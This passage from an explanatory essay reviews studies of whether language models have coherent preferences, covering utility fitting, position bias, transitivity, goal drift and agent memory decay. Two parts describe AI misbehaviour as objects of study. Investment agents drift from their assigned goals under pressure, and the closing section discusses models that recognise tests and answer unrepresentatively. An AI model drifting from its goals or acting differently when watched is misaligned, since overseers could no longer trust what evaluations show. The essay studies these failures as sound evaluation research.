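This weakens the claim that any behaviour can be rationalised, but doesn't refute it. Shah's recipe still works, because it gives a point for whatever the model does in each situation. But the utility now has to depend on the question, so a kayak offered beside a horse is a different prize from one offered beside a parrot. Herb excused his car shares in the same way. Anyone who makes this excuse for a model has to predict how the model will answer new questions, and the tester can ask thousands of them in an afternoon.

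Restarting doesn't remove randomness. Programs usually draw each token at random from the model's probabilities, so two runs with the same input can give different answers. A setting called temperature controls this, and at zero the program always takes the most probable token. Restarting also doesn't remove the effects of wording. "A kayak or a horse" and "a horse or a kayak" are different texts, and they put the model in different states. If a company runs the model on its own computers, the tester also has to trust the company not to change the weights or add hidden instructions between questions.

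### Five hundred outcomes in pairs

The best-known study of this kind is *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and showed them in pairs to 23 models. For each pair, they asked the model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked ten times at temperature 1, then swapped the order of the outcomes and asked again.

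To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has mean 1, y has mean 0 and both have variance 0.5, the model should pick x 84% of the time. A computer finds the means and variances that best fit the answers. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them, concentrating on outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

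Mazeika and colleagues then drew triples of outcomes at random and calculated the probability that each model's answers would form a cycle. This probability fell as models scored higher on a general-knowledge exam, and dropped below 1% for the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' answers more accurately than smaller models' answers. They concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

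The fall in cycles may be partly due to less random answers. Suppose a model ranks A above B above C and picks the better option 90% of the time. Its three pairwise choices will form a cycle 9% of the time, although its ranking has no cycle. If it picks the better option 99% of the time, the cycle rate falls to about 1%. Larger models in the study also gave more decisive answers, so a small model with a high cycle rate may still have a stable ranking, although a low rate in the larger models does show that they have one.

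### Always picking "A"

Some models favour whichever option comes first. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It always chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. They interpret "always A" as how the model expresses indifference when the prompt forces it to choose. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into 50–50, and utilities fitted to these averages predicted the models' other answers much better.

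This interpretation fits the example, but so does a preferential gap, like the fruit buyer's between an apple and an orange. A 50–50 average doesn't distinguish the two, but a tester could do so by raising the offer to $3,100. An indifferent model should then take the money in both orders, while a model with a gap may keep answering "A".

Mazeika and colleagues also varied the language, spelling, phrasing and option labels for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and found that the resulting utilities correlated strongly. Putting the questions after long records of programming work had little effect. These are good checks on the list of 500 outcomes as a whole, but a high correlation still allows many reversals between outcomes of similar value, where cycles are most likely.

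### Happiness and an alligator

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika's list and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, making seven-step ladders. One runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to a person feeling happier than ever before.

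*Incoherent Values?* tested models on ladders, which are series of outcomes ordered from worse to better. When 15 model configurations compared steps on the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The models then compared every step with 30 outside alternatives, 20 times each, with each option shown first in half the trials. A ladder passed against an alternative if the model never chose a higher step less often than a lower one. Across 16 configurations, only 59.5% of these tests passed. For example, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose ordinary happiness over saving an alligator less often than it chose mild happiness over saving the alligator.

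The pass rate makes the models look less consistent than they are. A model fails a ladder if it slips on any of the six upward steps, so if slips were independent, a slip rate of about 8% per step would produce a pass rate of 60%. Many slips also aren't cycles. A model that picks step 4 over the alligator 90% of the time and step 5 only 80% of the time has slipped, but it still prefers both to the alligator. The test can also be too lenient, because a model that always saves the alligator never slips. The curves for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score at 80.1%, were notably flat.

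The comparison between sizes is harder to dismiss. Reasoning here means that the model writes out its thinking before it answers.

| Model | Ladders passed without reasoning | Ladders passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model did best in both columns, and reasoning helped the smallest model more than a larger size did. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) also found in *Sparks of Rationality* that reasoning made models follow the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms more closely. But reasoning complicates a restart, because two runs that begin with the same question may produce different reasoning and so no longer be in the same state when they answer. A tester comparing them has to treat the reasoning as part of how the model chooses.

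### One ranking, several or none?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked whether random error around a single ranking could explain the cycles. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from lists of 50 items. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which American city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings, with randomly assigned labels.

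The researchers tested a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models violated this rule by more than chance would explain, even when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately. For example, GPT-OSS 20B mostly chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete.

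Their general result doesn't refute the model Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because it rules out only errors that are equally variable for every item. Suppose B and C have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, while A has a mean of 2 and a variance of 15.5. The formula then gives 60% for A over B, 84% for B over C and 69% for A over C. This breaks the rule because 69% is lower than 84%, but the preferences don't form a cycle. The model can't account for the athlete, the executive and the old woman, because no choice of means and variances can produce a cycle of three majority preferences.

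Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several coherent rankings and uses one of them at random each time. If so, the pension savers' cycle can occur within a single model. Such mixtures often predicted answers the researchers had held back better than a single ranking did. They attribute the multiple rankings to training on text by millions of writers with incompatible values. That may be right about moral dilemmas, but one model, OLMo 3 7B, needed the equivalent of nearly five rankings for the populations of American cities. Populations are matters of fact, so incompatible values presumably don't explain that result, but patchy knowledge could.

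As with the savers, if a mixture of rankings produces a model's choices, the percentages for "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" can't add up to more than 200%. If a model picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, but A over C only 60% of the time, it picks C over A 40% of the time and the total is 220%. No mixture of rankings fits these choices, even though the model's majority choices don't form a cycle.

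In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities on GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama 4 and Grok. They described violations of seven moral principles, such as loyalty and fairness, and asked each model which of two violations was worse. They used six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, which gave 12 sets of 21 comparisons per model. They switched reasoning off and took probabilities from the first token of each answer.

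| Requirement | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| The majority choices fit one ranking | 36 |
| At least 90% of choices in every pair fit one ranking | 8 |
| The choices fit some mixture of rankings | 13 |

A model that chose at random in each pair would meet the first requirement in about one set in 416, so meeting it in 36 of 60 sets is strong evidence of some order in the choices. But in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity, swapping the order of presentation changed the ranking or which violations occurred. In one of Grok's sets, the ranking almost reversed.

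Position bias can create an apparent ranking as well as disturb a real one. If a questionnaire always lists loyalty before fairness and fairness before authority, a model that always picks the first option will appear to rank the three consistently. Its ranking will reverse when the tester swaps the options. Something like this may have happened with Grok. A tester who used only one order would have counted Grok as coherent.

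Averaging the orders can also mislead. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models met both the first and third requirements, with nearly the same ranking. Yet Gemini hadn't met the mixture requirement in any single set. An invented example shows how this can happen.

| Choice | First order | Second order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
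| B over C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| C over A | 60% | 10% | 35% |

The majorities in each order form a cycle, and the two cycles run in opposite directions. Averaging the two orders gives the ranking A above B above C. Mazeika and colleagues had reason to average, since doing so cancels out a constant preference for answering "A". But a tester should look for cycles in each order before averaging, because the average may describe a ranking that the model never follows.

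### Portfolios, budgets and bets

Models choose much more consistently when the options are described by a few clear numbers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios described by expected return and risk, with each question in a separate session. After correcting for the position of the options, transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for several other models. No model chose a portfolio with both a lower return and a higher risk than the alternative.

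They then added a third portfolio that was worse than one of the original two. This often changed how strongly a model favoured one of the original portfolios over the other, which violates the constant-ratio rule that biologists test with decoys. On a scale where 1 means no violation, scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. Hunger can't explain this, because the two runs differ only in their text, which the extra option changes.

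Language models also score highly on economists' budget tests. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) discusses an experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods and averaged over 0.997 on Afriat's efficiency index. To calculate the index, an observer shrinks every budget by the same proportion and finds the largest fraction at which the choices don't conflict. The shopper with the rice and beans would score 0.8, because she spent $10 when the other basket cost $8. Andrews notes that richer settings would be more demanding. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested models as judges of long written answers, which have no prices, and found cycles at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

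Andrews also recommends giving the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, for a whole batch of questions, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. This is sensible when the role changes the preferences the model is supposed to have, but a model's answer still shouldn't depend on punctuation or language. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) explains how a trader could exploit this. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a claim is true, and the model values it at 60 cents in one format and 40 cents in another. The trader can buy the ticket from the model at 40 cents and sell it back at 60, making 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. The format isn't evidence about the claim, because whoever asks the question chooses it.

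A tester can also change a model's state without changing the options. Tak and colleagues induced fear in a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, either by describing the emotion in the prompt or by adding a pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity. A prompt suggesting even mild fear stopped the model from gambling at all. This looks like a change in taste, since a frightened agent may avoid risk and still be coherent. But the model's compliance with the axioms also fell slightly, and it fell further as the researchers strengthened the emotion.

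### Inconsistent answers without a cycle

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses "incoherence" for something else. It divides a model's error into bias, meaning a tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance, meaning scatter among answers:

error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0%. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average but has a variance of 16, so it has the same total error but an error-incoherence of 100%.

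Neither figure reveals a preference cycle. A model that always picks A over B, B over C and C over A has no variance, while a model with a perfect ranking that often picks the option it ranks lower has high variance. The measure also requires a right answer, which doesn't exist for preferences such as whether a kayak is better than a parrot.

The measure helps predict what kind of failure to expect. *The Hot Mess of AI* compares failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents, and failures dominated by bias to the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a synthetic environment, variance came to dominate as models grew larger. This is compatible with Mazeika's finding that larger models have fewer cycles, because a model could rank outcomes more consistently while its remaining errors on difficult tasks became more scattered.

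### Drifting from a goal

In ordinary use, a model isn't restarted before every choice. An agent built on a language model may work for hours, and everything it reads and does is added to the text that determines its next action.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The opening instructions gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent then received news of more profitable competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but no direct instruction to change its goal. In other runs, the agent had to pursue profit as a temporary step before returning to cutting emissions.

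The researchers compared each agent with a baseline run without these pressures. An agent that put 80% of its budget into suitable shares in the baseline and 60% under pressure had a drift score of 0.2. They repeated each test with 20 random seeds. When the agents had a plain instruction to maximise profit and the messages favoured lower emissions, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Yet the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for over 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. The models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to today's agents, but the test design still works.

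A high score can have causes other than a change in the agent's preferences. An email from an unhappy stakeholder is also information about what the fund's owners want, and a human manager might reasonably act on it. Arike and colleagues found evidence for a third explanation, that agents increasingly repeat patterns in a text as it gets longer. An agent that has bought oil shares for eight quarters may buy them again because its record is full of such purchases.

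### Losing a memory

Many agents also keep notes between conversations, and the notes can deteriorate while the weights stay the same. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested this in over 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions, with ten memory systems and six models. Repeated summarising can delete a detail, similar entries can crowd it out, and the agent can keep using an old value after someone has updated it. Replacing the model that maintains the notes can also lose facts that the previous model had kept.

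Zhu and colleagues asked an agent the same questions under three conditions to find out where its memory failed. In the first, the agent searched its own notes. In the second, they replaced its search with a perfect one. In the third, they gave it the relevant passages from the original conversations. If its accuracy were 50%, 70% and 90% respectively, poor searching would account for 20 points of error, poor note-taking for another 20, and the last 10 would be mistakes the agent makes even with the right passages in front of it.

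The method behind these factual questions can also be applied to preferences. Imagine a travel assistant that books a train for its client on Monday and a flight for the same journey on Friday. It may have forgotten that she hates flying, read about a rail strike, started to care more about speed than her comfort, or never had a stable preference between the two. A tester who has saved the full text and notes from both days can restart the assistant from either point.

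| Possible explanations | Comparison | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting or new information | Restore Monday's notes in one Friday copy, and delete the strike report from another | The change that brings back the train identifies the cause |
| Forgetting or a changed goal | Ask a Friday copy what the client wants, then remind it | An assistant that knows she hates flying and still books the flight hasn't forgotten |
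| New information or a changed goal | Give both days' copies the same facts about trains and flights | If they still disagree, the strike wasn't the reason |
| Forgetting or inconsistent preferences | Give every copy the complete notes before each question | A cycle that remains isn't due to missing notes |
| New information or inconsistent preferences | Ask about train, flight and coach in pairs, restarting from one saved copy each time | No news can arrive between the questions |
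| A changed goal or inconsistent preferences | Ask all three pairs on Monday's copy and again on Friday's | Two different rankings suggest a change, while a cycle within one day suggests inconsistency |

Testers should repeat each question and swap the order of the options, or they may mistake randomness or position bias for one of the four explanations. Reminding the assistant of its client's wishes can restore a goal it had dropped, so testers should question it before reminding it. Several explanations may also be true at once.

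### Weights, conversation or memory?

Whether a model's preferences count as coherent also depends on what the tester treats as the agent. Suppose a model's weights produce one of three rankings of A, B and C at random at the start of each conversation, and the model keeps that ranking until the conversation ends.

| What the tester examines | What he does | What he finds |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Asks each question in many new conversations | A majority cycle, with two thirds choosing A over B, B over C and C over A |
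| One conversation | Asks all three questions in a row | A ranking without a cycle |
| The model with its memory | Saves the first conversation's answers in notes that every later one reads | The same ranking every time, as long as the notes last |

All three results are correct. Someone who wants to know what a company is releasing to millions of users cares about the weights, and reporting the mixture would be more informative than calling it incoherent. A customer with one long task cares about the conversation. Conversely, a model with a stable ranking in new conversations can contradict itself after 50 pages of emails. Like the coffee drinkers, a model that answers all three questions in one conversation may choose its third answer to match the first two.

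A model's weights can change too. Buchanan and Foster trained some copies of Llama 3.1 8B to be almost indifferent to risk and others to avoid it more strongly, and the copies' choices closely matched these targets. If a company made such an update halfway through a test, the combined answers might form a cycle even if each version ranked the options coherently. Unlike the smokers in the British survey, the old version needn't disappear, and a tester who has kept its weights can put the same question to both versions.

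### When the model recognises a test

A restart returns the model to the state that the test's text produces, which may not be its state in ordinary use. Users rarely ask an assistant to choose between two items, such as a kayak and a horse, and reply with a single letter. If the model recognises the question as a test, and recognising tests affects its answers, every restart will reproduce the same unrepresentative state. The answers could then be perfectly transitive and still poorly predict what the model does in ordinary use. Placing programming records before the question, as Mazeika and colleagues did, doesn't remove this problem, because the question still obviously comes from a questionnaire.

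Other evidence from the same study shows how large the gap might be. The researchers asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a museum, and checked whether the answer was the one with the highest fitted utility. The largest models gave that answer just over 60% of the time. Some of the mismatches may have occurred because a model didn't think of every painting.

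A tester can narrow the gap by hiding the choice in a task. For example, he can ask the travel assistant to book a journey, with both tickets available and the same facts in the text as in a questionnaire about whether it prefers trains, then compare the booking with its questionnaire answer. If they differ, the questionnaire measured something other than what guides the assistant's bookings. Even if they agree, the assistant may have recognised both as tests.
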